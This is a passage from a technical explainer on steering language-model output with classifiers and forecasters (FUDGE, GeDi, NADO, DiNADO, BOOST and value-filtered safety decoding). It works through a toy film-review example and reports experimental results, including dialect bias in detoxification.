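| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.50 |
| Easiest of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE, λ = 0.8 | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.33 |

The gain is large but comes from a small study. With 36 replies per method, FUDGE's result works out to 30 understood replies, against 21 for each of the two methods tied for second. (The simple prompt's 39.4 per cent corresponds to 13 out of 33, so a few of its replies seem to be missing.) Replies within one conversation also depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent replies would. Jin and colleagues report wide variation between students and caution that results for Japanese may not carry over to other languages.

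They also found that the prompted versions drifted back towards near-native Japanese as a conversation went on, while FUDGE showed no meaningful upward drift. This is probably because the instruction sits at the start of a growing conversation, whereas the predictor is applied again at every token. The two approaches can be combined, and the FUDGE chatbot also had instructions to keep its language simple. The predictor needed one graphics processor in addition to the five that ran the 72-billion-parameter model, and took 15.5 hours to train on a single processor.

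## GeDi: getting the forecast from two class-conditional language models

FUDGE runs its predictor once for every candidate token, so it considers only the 200 most probable ones. *DIRECTOR* (2022), a later paper on controlled generation, calls the method inefficient for this reason. Scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary at every step of a 100-token text would take about five million runs. A classifier that reads from left to right, like FUDGE's recurrent networks, can store its state for the prefix and process only the new token, but one that reads in both directions, like BERT, has to process the whole extended prefix each time.

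*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores every token in the vocabulary using two runs of a small language model. The name is short for "generative discriminator", because the method uses a text-generating model as a classifier.

### Two runs for the whole vocabulary

A language model returns a probability for every possible next token each time it runs. GeDi's guide is a class-conditional language model, which learns from labelled texts with the name of the class, called a control code, placed in front. During generation, the program runs the guide on the prefix twice, once with the code for the wanted class and once with the code for the unwanted one. Every candidate token then has two probabilities, and Bayes' rule turns them into a posterior, the probability of the wanted class given the extended prefix:

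P(wanted | prefix + token) = P(wanted) · L₊ / [P(wanted) · L₊ + P(unwanted) · L₋]

L₊ is the likelihood of the extended prefix under the wanted code, which is the product of the guide's probabilities for all its tokens. L₋ is the same product under the unwanted code. The program has both products for the old prefix from earlier steps, so for each candidate it only has to multiply each by one more probability and then divide, which takes almost no time.

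Suppose the guide has learned perfectly from 1,000 texts that the base model of the film example wrote, of which 490 are favourable.

| Next token | Probability with the favourable code | Probability with the unfavourable code | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.408 | 0.588 | 0.4 |
| great | 0.551 | 0.059 | 0.9 |
| dull | 0.041 | 0.353 | 0.1 |

For "not", the posterior is 0.49 × 0.408 / (0.49 × 0.408 + 0.51 × 0.588) = 0.4. All three posteriors equal the true success probabilities.

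The first column of probabilities is already the target distribution, so here the guide could write the text without the base model. In practice, the guide is smaller and trained on only a narrow kind of text. Salesforce's *GeDi* page, written for a general audience, shows a guide trained on film reviews writing by itself. Given the positive code and the opening of a scene from a book, it soon drifts into a review that praises the cast and director. Comparing each word's probabilities under the two codes removes most of this bias. "Cinematic" is likely in both positive and negative reviews, so its two probabilities nearly cancel and the guide gives it little or no advantage.

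*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on pretrained models, notes that GeDi, unlike FUDGE, doesn't have to limit its scoring to the top candidates, but calls the benefit an untested intuition. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) avoids the repeated runs without a class-conditional model. Its classifier predicts the final label for each candidate token from the internal activations that the base model has already computed for the prefix, so the base model doesn't have to run again for each candidate.

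GeDi computes its scores before the program chooses a token, so the program can avoid a word that would put the text in the wrong class. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) steers models that reveal the hidden tokens of a text step by step, but it updates the class posterior only after a token has appeared, too late to avoid that token. The paper lists this as a shortcoming when the aim is to avoid a class.

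### Whose future the posterior forecasts

Salesforce describes the posterior as the probability that a candidate token "would lead to a positive or negative sequence". This description is correct under ideal conditions, and it would make the guide a future discriminator even though the guide isn't trained on labelled prefixes.

If the guide has learned its labelled corpus perfectly, its likelihood for a prefix under the favourable code is the share of favourable texts that begin with that prefix. Multiplying by P(wanted) gives the share of all texts that begin this way and are favourable. The denominator adds the unfavourable texts that begin this way. The posterior is therefore

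P(wanted | prefix) = favourable texts that begin with the prefix / all texts that begin with the prefix.

This is the same share q that FUDGE's classifier approaches in training, so the posterior is a forecast of the final label.

Like q, the guide's score reflects how texts in the labelled corpus end. Suppose the reviewers who wrote the corpus follow "not" with "bad" 80 per cent of the time, while the base model does so 40 per cent of the time. The guide then scores "not" at 0.8. If the other two scores stay correct, the products are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.02, and the probability of "not" becomes 0.58 instead of 0.408. The sampler therefore writes "not bad" too often, even though the guide fits its corpus perfectly.

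Krause and colleagues' implementation of GeDi also departs from these ideal conditions by adding an extra training loss, a correction for length and an exponent.

### A loss that covers only finished texts

A class-conditional model trained only to predict the next token can be a mediocre classifier. Most of its training goes into words that reveal little about the class. Krause and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

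generative loss = average over texts of −(1/T) · sum of ln P(token | earlier tokens, class)

discriminative loss = average over texts of −ln P(class | whole text)

total loss = λ · generative loss + (1 − λ) · discriminative loss

T is the number of tokens in the text, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. According to Salesforce, training on both losses produces much stronger classifiers and more effective steering than generative training alone.

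The second loss does not directly measure predictions for prefixes. Two guides could both give "The film was not bad" a posterior of 0.99 and "The film was not good" a posterior of 0.01, but give "The film was not" different posteriors, 0.4 and 0.1. Their discriminative losses on these texts would be identical. Only the generative loss favours the guide with the correct forecast, and a smaller λ gives that loss less weight.

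FUDGE's loss covers every prefix, so it would penalise the score of 0.1. GeDi's discriminative loss would do the same if it were applied to every prefix.

### Dividing by length

In the plain version of Bayes' rule, evidence accumulates over the text. In a toy example from Salesforce, a guide scores the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" The average loss per token is 2.4 with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one. If the sentence has eight tokens, the gap of 0.5 per token adds up to 4, and with equal priors the posterior for the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. After 50 tokens with the same average gap, the odds would exceed ten billion to one. A guide that is slightly wrong at every token would therefore give a wrong answer a probability close to 1, and no single candidate could change that probability much.

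GeDi prevents this by raising each likelihood to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale that the guide learns in training:

P(wanted | prefix) = P(wanted) · L₊^(α/t) / [P(wanted) · L₊^(α/t) + P(unwanted) · L₋^(α/t)]

With a scale of 1, the eight-token sentence now gets a posterior of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.622. If the gap is also 0.5 per token over the first four tokens, the plain posterior rises from 0.881 after four tokens to 0.982 after eight, while the normalised posterior is 0.622 at both points.

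So the normalised posterior measures the average tone of the text so far and doesn't depend on how much text is still to come. The discriminative loss fits α to finished texts. A short opening then gets the same score as a finished text with the same average gap between the codes, as it would from a prefix classifier.

Krause and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used GeDi to avoid toxic language. They report in their appendix that the guide tended to end texts early because it could not evaluate unfinished text.

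Dividing by length also weakens the effect of each new token. Suppose the earlier tokens favour neither class, and one candidate is twice as likely under the wanted code as under the unwanted one. Plain Bayes raises the posterior from 0.5 to 0.667, but at position 50, with a scale of 1, the normalised posterior rises only to about 0.5035. The candidate's advantage over a neutral token is therefore less than 1 per cent, compared with a third under plain Bayes.

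### The exponent ω

To restore the strength of the steering, GeDi raises the posterior to a power:

new probability of token ∝ p(token | prefix) · P(wanted | prefix + token)^ω

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to sum to 1. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. The table shows how much a token gains over a neutral one when it is twice as likely under the wanted code, again with neutral earlier text and a scale of 1.

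| Position | Normalised posterior | Factor with ω = 1 | Factor with ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | about 5,600 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 1.035 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 0.5035 | 1.007 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 0.501 | 1.002 | 1.05 |

Without length normalisation, the factor would be 1.333 at every position. The exponent therefore makes the steering far too strong at the start and too weak later, and the two effects balance at about position 36. A larger learned scale would move that point proportionally later.

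For a yes-or-no judgement, requiring 30 judges to approve a text independently is the same condition as requiring one, so it can't justify an exponent of 30. A finished text has a success probability of either 1 or 0, and both numbers stay the same when raised to the 30th power. If one judge applying the rule finds the text good, so will the other 29. The set of good texts and p(text | good) therefore stay the same, and the exact rule still multiplies each token's probability by g, rather than g^30.

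The film example shows what an exponent does to exact success probabilities:

| Next token | ω = 1 (correct) | ω = 2 | ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.408 | 0.246 | practically 0 |
| great | 0.551 | 0.748 | practically 1 |
| dull | 0.041 | 0.006 | practically 0 |

If the later steps also use exact success probabilities, every finished text is favourable in all three cases, so a higher exponent cannot raise the success rate. It only makes favourable texts rarer when their openings leave the outcome uncertain, and by ω = 30 nearly every text is "great fun".

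An exponent can make sense when finished texts receive graded scores. If s(text) lies between 0 and 1, then s(text)^30 is a valid weight, like the tilts in the first section. But the correct value for a prefix is the average of s^30 over its completions, whereas GeDi raises a single score for the prefix to the 30th power. This gives far too low a value to prefixes whose completions could still score high or low. For example, if half of the completions score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the average of s^30 is about 0.02. The average score is 0.5, and 0.5^30 is about one in a billion.

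### Removing tokens altogether

Finally, GeDi discards some candidate tokens. It keeps tokens in descending order of posterior until their new probabilities add up to at least ρ. It also keeps every token with a posterior above τ, since there is little reason to forbid a token that is so likely to fit the desired class. It sets the probability of the remaining tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Krause and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8.

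With the exact posteriors and ω = 1, "great" has a new probability of 0.551, which reaches 0.2 by itself. "Not" has a posterior of only 0.4, so the filter removes it and wrongly rules out "not bad", even though every forecast is exact.

Salesforce says the combination of weighting and filter worked well in practice and that many other heuristics are possible. Some of its published samples also use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. The aim was to produce text with the wanted property, not to sample faithfully from p(text | good).

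### What GeDi achieved on GPT-2

Krause and colleagues used a model with 345 million parameters to guide the largest version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 1.5 billion. Generating a token took 0.060 seconds without guidance, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, the earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the base model's activations. GeDi added about 60 per cent to the running time, but the increase depends on the relative size of the guide. In a separate test, *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a guide of similar size with a base model half as large, and the running time nearly tripled.

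For sentiment, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on film reviews and then had GPT-2 continue openings from books. Human raters found the guided text as book-like as unguided text, and GeDi controlled tone well compared with other methods. One continuation turns a scene around a laptop into a warm description of a city and its people, with no mention of films. Comparing the two codes therefore seems to remove the subject matter of the reviews, as intended.

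The detoxification test used 100 openings that tend to provoke toxic text. Raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3 and linguistic quality from 1 to 4. With GeDi, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 and quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44. The evidence for the rise in quality is weak (p = 0.05).

The topic guide was trained on news articles about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Its control codes were the word "true" or "false" followed by the name of a topic. Because the topic is an ordinary word, a user can enter one that never appeared as a label. With "climate", GPT-2 produced a news story about ocean acidification. Salesforce suggests that this works because the guide was initialized from a smaller GPT-2, which had already learned how words relate to each other. But the training labels don't determine the correct posterior for "climate", so users have to test how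 well the guide handles each new topic.

### Steering with the likelihood ratio alone

Liu and colleagues use two language models in a similar way but skip the posterior. They fine-tune one model on wanted text and another on unwanted text, and multiply each base probability by a power of the ratio between them:

new probability ∝ p(token | prefix) · [P₊(token | prefix) / P₋(token | prefix)]^strength

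This ratio also appears in Bayes' rule. Before length normalisation, the odds of the wanted class after a token equal the odds before it times the ratio. While the wanted class is unlikely, its probability nearly equals its odds, so with a strength of 1 the method of Liu and colleagues closely matches Bayes' rule. Once the wanted class is nearly certain, Bayes' rule gives almost every token the same weight, so the base model's probabilities barely change, but weighting by the ratio still shifts them as much as before. Liu and colleagues set the strength to 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment, which makes the shift larger.

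They compared the methods on GPT-2 Large. For toxicity, they generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings and counted the openings for which an automatic classifier labelled at least one continuation toxic. For sentiment, they used 5,000 openings that GPT-2 continues positively about half the time. They tested PPLM on only a tenth of the openings because it is slow. The ratio method in the table uses guides about the same size as GeDi's.

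| Method | Openings with a toxic text | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive texts | Perplexity, sentiment test | Seconds per 20-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 29.3 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 52.7% | 142.1 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 86.0% | 58.4 | 0.276 |
| Likelihood ratio | 12.5% | 32.5 | 94.3% | 43.2 | 0.240 |

GeDi's sentiment guide was trained on film reviews, while the openings came from ordinary web pages, so the result confirms that the control carries over to other kinds of text. But perplexity roughly doubled in both tests, which seems to conflict with raters' judgement that GeDi's detoxified text was slightly better written than GPT-2's. The perplexity tests and the ratings used different openings and different measures of quality, and Liu and colleagues drew tokens at random, so each result may be right for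 its own setting.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models' probabilities steer better when used directly than when turned into class probabilities. Their comparison doesn't isolate that step, because GeDi also has the discriminative loss, the length normalisation, the filter and a penalty on repeated words. Different training data is a less likely explanation, at least for sentiment, because GeDi's control became 1 to 2 percentage points worse when they retrained its guide on their own review data.

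The number of candidate tokens may matter too. Liu and colleagues first discard the base model's least probable tokens and apply the ratio only to the rest, so the guides can't bring back a very unlikely word. GeDi can, which helps when the only good continuation is rare but also gives the guide more chances to promote a word that doesn't fit.

### When the labels follow the dialect

The labels a guide learns from limit how good it can be. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GeDi and three other detoxification methods on harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They measured how well each steered model predicted the tweets.

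They set ω to 0.3 because GeDi's default exponent of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. When generating text, a model can avoid any word to which the guide gives a low posterior. A model that predicts an existing tweet must assign a probability to every word in it, and raising a low posterior to the 30th power makes that probability almost zero.

Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the others. As Xu and colleagues increased ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. They attribute this to the training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so the dialect and the names of minority groups appear under the toxic label too often. The guide learns these associations, and a larger ω magnifies them. Part of the overall loss in quality probably occurs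 because the guide learned from online comments and the test used tweets.

In a separate test, crowdworkers compared each method's continuations of both kinds of tweets with those of unguided GPT-2. They preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often after African-American English openings as after the others. The other methods showed the same kind of bias, including one that generates ten texts and returns the one its classifier rates least toxic. Changing how GeDi combines the two likelihoods would therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

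## NADO: learning the forecast from the base model's own text

The chance that an unfinished text will be judged a success depends on who finishes it. FUDGE's formality predictor learned from sentences people wrote about entertainment and music, and GeDi's guide learned from film reviews, so their forecasts reflect how those writers finish a text. In practice the steered model writes the rest, but the identity from the first section requires the success rate when the unchanged base model does.

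NADO (NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle) estimates that rate directly. Meng and colleagues sample texts from the base model, judge each finished text, and train a small model to predict that judgement from the unfinished text.

### Whose continuations count

Forecasting success under the steered model fails at the first token in the film example, even though that model will write the rest. If later steering is perfect, it always completes "not" as "not bad", "great" as "great fun" and "dull" as "dull at first". Every opening then has a success probability of 1, so the forecast doesn't change the first token's probabilities.

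| Next token | Base probability | Success if the base model finishes | New probability | Success if the steered model finishes | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.408 | 1 | 0.5 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.551 | 1 | 0.3 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 1 | 0.2 |

Every finished text is favourable with either forecast, but with the wrong one "dull at first" appears 20 per cent of the time instead of 4.1. So g measures how much of the base model's probability goes to good endings after a given token, not how the steered text will turn out. The sampler needs that amount to produce good texts in the same proportions as the base model does.

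Masking bans only hopeless prefixes, those with no good completion. It has the same fault, since it also gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first section. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies rules of this kind and calls them prefix filters. These are short programs that read unfinished output and reject it if it has gone wrong. A filter is sound if it rejects only hopeless prefixes, and complete if it rejects all of them.

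If the program responds to a rejection by picking another token at the same position, even a sound and complete filter produces the skewed distribution above. Kim and colleagues instead discard the whole attempt and start again from the prompt, using the adaptive rejection sampling mentioned in the first section. This keeps the correct proportions when the filter is sound and complete.

The restarts use extra tokens. Kim and colleagues had a larger language model write filters from examples of each model's typical errors. Sampling with these filters took 26.5 per cent more tokens for summaries of dialogues and 60.5 per cent more for functions in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote TypeScript, the increase was 400 per cent, because the model often went wrong only at the end, for example by adding an explanation after the code. The learned filters may also reject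 good texts that the model rarely writes.

### The target, and a softer version of it

NADO starts from an oracle, a function that returns 1 if a finished text is good and 0 otherwise. The oracle also takes the input, such as a list of keywords or a sentence to translate. The solution is the identity from the first section, with the input included in every prefix.

As the first section noted, this solution is also the nearest distribution to the base model that writes only good texts, provided the KL divergence runs from the new distribution to the base model. The proof takes one line. Let q be any distribution that writes only good texts. On those texts p(text) equals g(prompt) · p(text | good), so

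KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(text | good)) + ln(1/g(prompt)).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is p(text | good). In the film example, the remaining distance is ln(1/0.49), or 0.71 nats.

The softer version asks for a share r of good texts instead of all of them. The weights are α = r/g(prompt) for good texts and β = (1 − r)/(1 − g(prompt)) for the rest, and the rule for each token becomes

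new probability ∝ p(token | prefix) · [α · g(prefix + token) + β · (1 − g(prefix + token))].

For the film example with r = 0.8, α is 1.63 and β is 0.39. The new probabilities are 0.444 for "not", 0.453 for "great" and 0.103 for "dull". The direction that Meng and colleagues print, KL(p‖q), also works here, because q no longer excludes any text. Both directions have the same solution, which keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the good texts and among the bad ones. As r approaches 1, that solution approaches p(text | good), so the formula for the strict case is correct even though its stated objective is not.

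Meng and colleagues tested only the strict case. The soft case would need a more accurate forecast, because if every estimate of g is too high by the same factor, the error cancels in the strict rule but not in the soft one.

### Training on rollouts

For each input, NADO samples several rollouts from the base model, and the oracle labels each one. Training then works as in FUDGE, with the same loss and with each prefix given the final label of its text. Because the texts come from the base model, the best possible forecast approaches g.

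Yang and Klein had already used the base model's own text for couplets and topics. NADO generalizes this into a method that needs only an oracle, not labelled text, and adds two things to it.

NADO is also faster than FUDGE, which runs its predictor on 200 extended prefixes per token. NADO processes the prefix once and outputs a success probability for every token in the vocabulary. It can run in parallel with the base model, and Meng and colleagues put the total time at no more than twice the base model's. But a rollout contains only one next token at each position, so it provides a label for only one of these tens of thousands of outputs, and NADO has to generalise to get the others right.

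The other addition is a penalty that does reach them. It compares the forecast for a prefix, b, with the average forecast one token later, a:

a = sum over tokens of p(token | prefix) · R(prefix + token), b = R(prefix)

penalty = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

R is NADO's estimate of g. By the averaging property, exact success probabilities give a = b, so the penalty is zero. If NADO gave the three film openings their correct values but gave the prefix 0.6 instead of 0.49, the penalty would be 0.025. The penalty needs no labels, because a and b both come from models. It would be useless on its own, since forecasting 0.5 for every prefix also makes it zero, so NADO adds it to the main loss with a weight λ. Meng and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for translation and 1.0 for keywords. They also prove that the averaging property stops errors from building up with length (the section on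 errors covers the proof).

### When the base model almost never succeeds

Training on rollouts gets difficult when good texts are rare. Suppose two equally common next tokens have success probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0002. Correct steering makes the first ten times as likely as the second. A predictor that outputs 0.0011 for both leaves them equally likely, yet its average loss is only about 0.0004 higher than that of the exact forecast. With 32 rollouts per input, the training data would also contain only one good text for every 28 inputs.

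*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of gradients, the slopes that training follows. For a good text, the loss is −ln s, and its slope with respect to the output s is −1/s. At s = 0.001, the slope for a good text is about 1,000 times as steep as for a bad one, so training takes a sudden large step whenever a good text appears. This argument is weaker for an ordinary classifier, which computes s by applying a sigmoid function to an unrestricted number. The slope with respect to that number is s minus the label, which never exceeds 1 in size. Good examples are still scarce either way.

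Meng and colleagues use importance sampling to get more of them. They sample from a steered model built on a partly trained NADO, which succeeds more often than the base model, and multiply each text's loss by

p(text) / q̂(text),

where q̂ is the distribution that the text actually came from. Averaged over many texts, the weighted loss equals the loss on the base model's own rollouts.

Suppose the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the partly steered one succeeds half the time, with the relative probabilities among good texts and among bad texts unchanged. A good text has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a bad one has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Among 1,000 samples there are about 500 good texts with a total weight of 1 and 500 bad ones with a total weight of 999. The weighted success rate is still 0.001, but the predictor can learn from about 500 good texts instead of one.

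Without the weights, NADO would learn how often the partly steered model succeeds, when it needs to learn how often the base model does. The weights work only if q̂ can still produce every text the base model can. Each weight is a product over all the tokens in a text, so for long texts a few very large weights can dominate the average.

The warm-up produces a partly trained NADO. It takes texts that satisfy the oracle and adjusts NADO, but not the base model, so that the combined model gives those texts a high probability. This is ordinary supervised training, and it doesn't depend on sampling satisfactory texts by chance.

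### Sentences from keywords

The main test was CommonGen, where each task is to write a plausible sentence containing a few given words, such as "look", "forward" and "discuss". The words may appear in any order and in other forms, such as "looked". Two versions of GPT-2 Large served as base models. One had learned to write from a keyword list, while the other had learned only the style of the sentences and never received the keywords. NADO, a four-layer network, received them in both cases. Coverage is the share of the required words that appear in the sentence.

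| Base model | Training of NADO | BLEU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the keywords | none (base model alone) | 23.5 | 87.0% |
| Sees the keywords | warm-up only | 24.8 | 90.2% |
| Sees the keywords | rollouts only | 30.8 | 97.1% |
| Sees the keywords | warm-up and rollouts | 30.3 | 95.9% |
| Doesn't see them | none (base model alone) | 3.9 | 8.5% |
| Doesn't see them | warm-up only | 20.9 | 79.7% |
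| Doesn't see them | warm-up and rollouts | 26.2 | 96.1% |

NADO raised coverage from 8.5 to 96.1 per cent with a base model that never sees the keywords, an impressive gain that came mostly from the warm-up. The warm-up's supervised training alone reached 79.7 per cent, and the forecast learned from rollouts added the rest. When the base model already saw the keywords, nearly all the gain came from the forecast, and the warm-up made results slightly worse. The warm-up also contributed most on news sentences with four keywords in a fixed order, where it raised coverage from 0.9 to 66.7 per cent for a model that didn't see the keywords, and adding the forecast raised it to 92.3.

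Crowdworkers also rated the steered sentences higher than those from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. On a scale from 1 to 3, the steered sentences scored 2.47 overall, compared with 2.37 for the fine-tuned model's and 2.56 for sentences written by people. The gain over the fine-tuned model is modest but statistically significant (p < 0.02).

Meng and colleagues sampled the rollouts from only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80 per cent, so strictly speaking NADO forecast the success of a truncated base model. They did not run FUDGE or GeDi on this task, arguing that both need positive and negative examples, which the data don't include. But labelled rollouts supply both, so a FUDGE classifier could have learned from the same texts. That comparison would have shown how much NADO's own additions contribute.

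In tests without the penalty, NADO still got the keywords into the sentences even after long training, but the quality of the sentences fell as it overfitted. Quality held up much better with the penalty.

### Formal translation

Meng and colleagues repeated Yang and Klein's translation experiment on informal Spanish telephone calls, and their base model was the same translator. They sampled eight translations for each of 10,000 source sentences and used FUDGE's formality model to judge only the finished translations.

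| Method | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, ordinary sampling of rollouts | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, rollouts at temperature 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, rollouts at temperature 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

Meng and colleagues used higher temperatures to flatten the translator's probabilities, because the eight translations of a sentence were otherwise usually identical. Weights in the loss correct for this change, as in importance sampling. The effect on the scores is too small to mean much without repeated runs, which they didn't do because of the cost.

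NADO leads FUDGE by about three BLEU points, a much larger margin. Meng and colleagues conjecture that the lead comes from matching distributions, since NADO learned from the translator's own sentences while FUDGE's predictor learned from a separate collection. The theory supports this, but the experiment also changes several other things.

The most important difference is that NADO has access to the Spanish source through the translator's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, while FUDGE's predictor receives only the English written so far. If eight sampled translations are usually identical, the source almost determines how the English will continue. After an opening such as "So, you", FUDGE's predictor has to average over every sentence that could begin this way, but NADO's input includes the "eh" that comes later in the Spanish. Training FUDGE's predictor on the translator's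 own output would not have given it this information.

NADO's rollouts also came from telephone calls like those in the test, whereas FUDGE's training sentences were about entertainment and music. A predictor may do better on calls because it was trained on calls, regardless of where the translations came from. The two methods also use different networks, and only NADO has the penalty. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference, since NADO had 80,000 examples and FUDGE had about 105,000.

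Testing NADO without the source as input, or FUDGE's predictor with it, would separate these causes, but the paper reports neither experiment. The result is good evidence that NADO as a whole beats FUDGE on this task, but weak evidence that matching distributions is the reason.

### DiNADO: fixing the scale of the forecast

The warm-up leaves the scale of the forecasts undetermined, a flaw that Lu and colleagues set out to fix. (Two of them, Sidi Lu and Nanyun Peng, also worked on the original NADO.) The warm-up adjusts only the steered probabilities, and a factor common to all the forecasts cancels when the sampler rescales those probabilities. Forecasts of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 therefore steer exactly like forecasts of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. The later training on rollouts, where the scale matters, starts from an arbitrary value.

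DiNADO splits each forecast in two:

R(prefix + token) = β(prefix) · r(token | prefix)

The factor r compares the tokens with each other and has a fixed total or maximum. The factor β carries the scale, and the warm-up leaves it alone. (It has nothing to do with the β in the soft constraint.)

The DiNADO-Hard variant uses a formula to compute β at each step from the step before, so the averaging property always holds and no penalty is needed. However, an error at the start spreads to later steps. In the film example, the correct values of r are 0.286, 0.643 and 0.071, and β is 1.4, which gives "great" a success probability of 0.9. If the model estimates the prompt's success probability at 0.6 instead of 0.49, β becomes 1.71 and the probability for "great" becomes 1.10, which is impossible. Lu and colleagues attribute the variant's poor results to such errors. On CommonGen it scored 28.9 BLEU,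 below the original NADO's 30.8, with almost the same coverage.

DiNADO-Soft learns β and keeps the penalty. Lu and colleagues combined it with a more efficient way to use rollouts, in which they remove duplicates and weight each distinct text by its probability under the base model instead of by how often it came up. The table shows coverage on CommonGen.

| Rollouts per keyword list | NADO | DiNADO-Soft | DiNADO-Soft with weighting |
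|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 32 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 97.9% |

With four rollouts, NADO and plain fine-tuning both reach 87.4 per cent. The weighting makes the largest difference here, while at 32 rollouts the methods perform almost equally, so the new formula mainly reduces the number of samples needed. The weighting also carries a risk, because a short list of the most probable texts can leave out good ones that are individually rare.

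DiNADO-Merge removes the separate network. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model and obtains r from the ratio between the copy's token probabilities and the original's, while the rollouts still come from the original. After training, the copy generates text on its own, with no extra computation per token. It reached 32.3 BLEU and 98.4 per cent coverage, or 34.3 and 98.5 with a further step that reranks candidate sentences. However, the result is a fine-tuned model, so developers need access to the base model's weights and can no longer attach the control to an unchanged model.

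### BOOST: a score instead of a verdict

*BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) replaced the yes-or-no oracle with a common-sense score for the finished sentence, because a sentence can contain every keyword and still be absurd. The scorer extracts claims such as "a girl is capable of blowing candles", compares them with the output of a model of everyday knowledge, and averages the results. NADO then forecasts the expected score, which is the expected weight V from the first section.

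They also tried multiplying the score by the keyword check, so that a sentence missing a keyword scores zero. They computed this product on finished texts and used a single NADO model to forecast it. This avoids FUDGE's assumption that separate properties are independent given the prefix.

Raters judged common sense on a scale from 1 to 4. The results below are for GPT-2 Large on CommonGen.

| Oracle | Common sense, human raters | Coverage |
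|---|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | 2.31 | 90.7% |
| Keywords only | 2.38 | 96.1% |
| Common-sense score only | 2.64 | 90.9% |
| Both, multiplied | 2.54 | 96.1% |

The combined oracle kept the full gain in coverage and most of the gain in common sense. Given "ant", "eat" and "telephone", NADO with keywords alone wrote that the ant ate the phone, while the combined version produced "An ant eating a dead fly on the telephone." With Alpaca-7B, a larger model tuned to follow instructions, the gain was smaller (from 3.19 to 3.36) when the prompt already included examples.

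The forecast can't be better than the score it learns from, and this score has a correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings. Using the score directly as a weight steers the model only gently, since it doubles the probability of a sentence that scores 0.8 relative to one that scores 0.4. The method also needs many rollouts. Tian and colleagues used 1.5 million from GPT-2 and 300,000 from Alpaca, and list this as a limitation.

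### Filtering by the base model's success rate

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the base model's probability of finishing safely, even though a different model writes the text. It bans every token after which that probability is below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities.

In the film example, a threshold of 0.3 bans "dull" and leaves "not" with probability 0.625 and "great" with 0.375. A threshold above zero but no higher than 0.1 allows all three words, which gives the same result as the mask of hopeless prefixes. So the filter doesn't reproduce p(text | good), even with exact values of g. It is meant to leave the base model alone unless the text is at risk of being judged bad.

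Einbinder and colleagues distinguish this success probability from the probability of success if the filtered model writes the rest, and prove that the second is at least as high after every prefix the filtered model can reach. After "not", for instance, the base model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the filtered model always succeeds because it also bans every bad ending at the next step. Once the filter is applied, the base model's success rate is therefore a lower limit on the filtered model's success rate rather than a forecast of it.

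The base model's rate also allows a bound on unnecessary interventions, cases in which the filter would disturb a text that the base model would have finished safely. For a prompt with a base success rate of p₀, the share of safe texts that ever fall below the threshold is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p₀)/p₀.

With p₀ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this is about 1.2 per cent. The proof relies on the averaging property under the base model, so it would fail for success rates that assume steering. It also fails for learned estimates, which is why Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe texts from the base model.

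In one comparison, the share of harmless responses rose from 84 to 93.5 per cent on one set of prompts, from 76 to 93.5 on another and from 86 to 92.5 on a third. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training data for safety and judged the test responses, so part of the gain may reflect that model's particular standard of safety.

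## Reward models and unfinished text

Many chatbot developers already have a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score and is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They could steer with this model instead of training a forecaster. But people compared finished answers, and steering requires a score for an unfinished one.

### How a reward model learns to score

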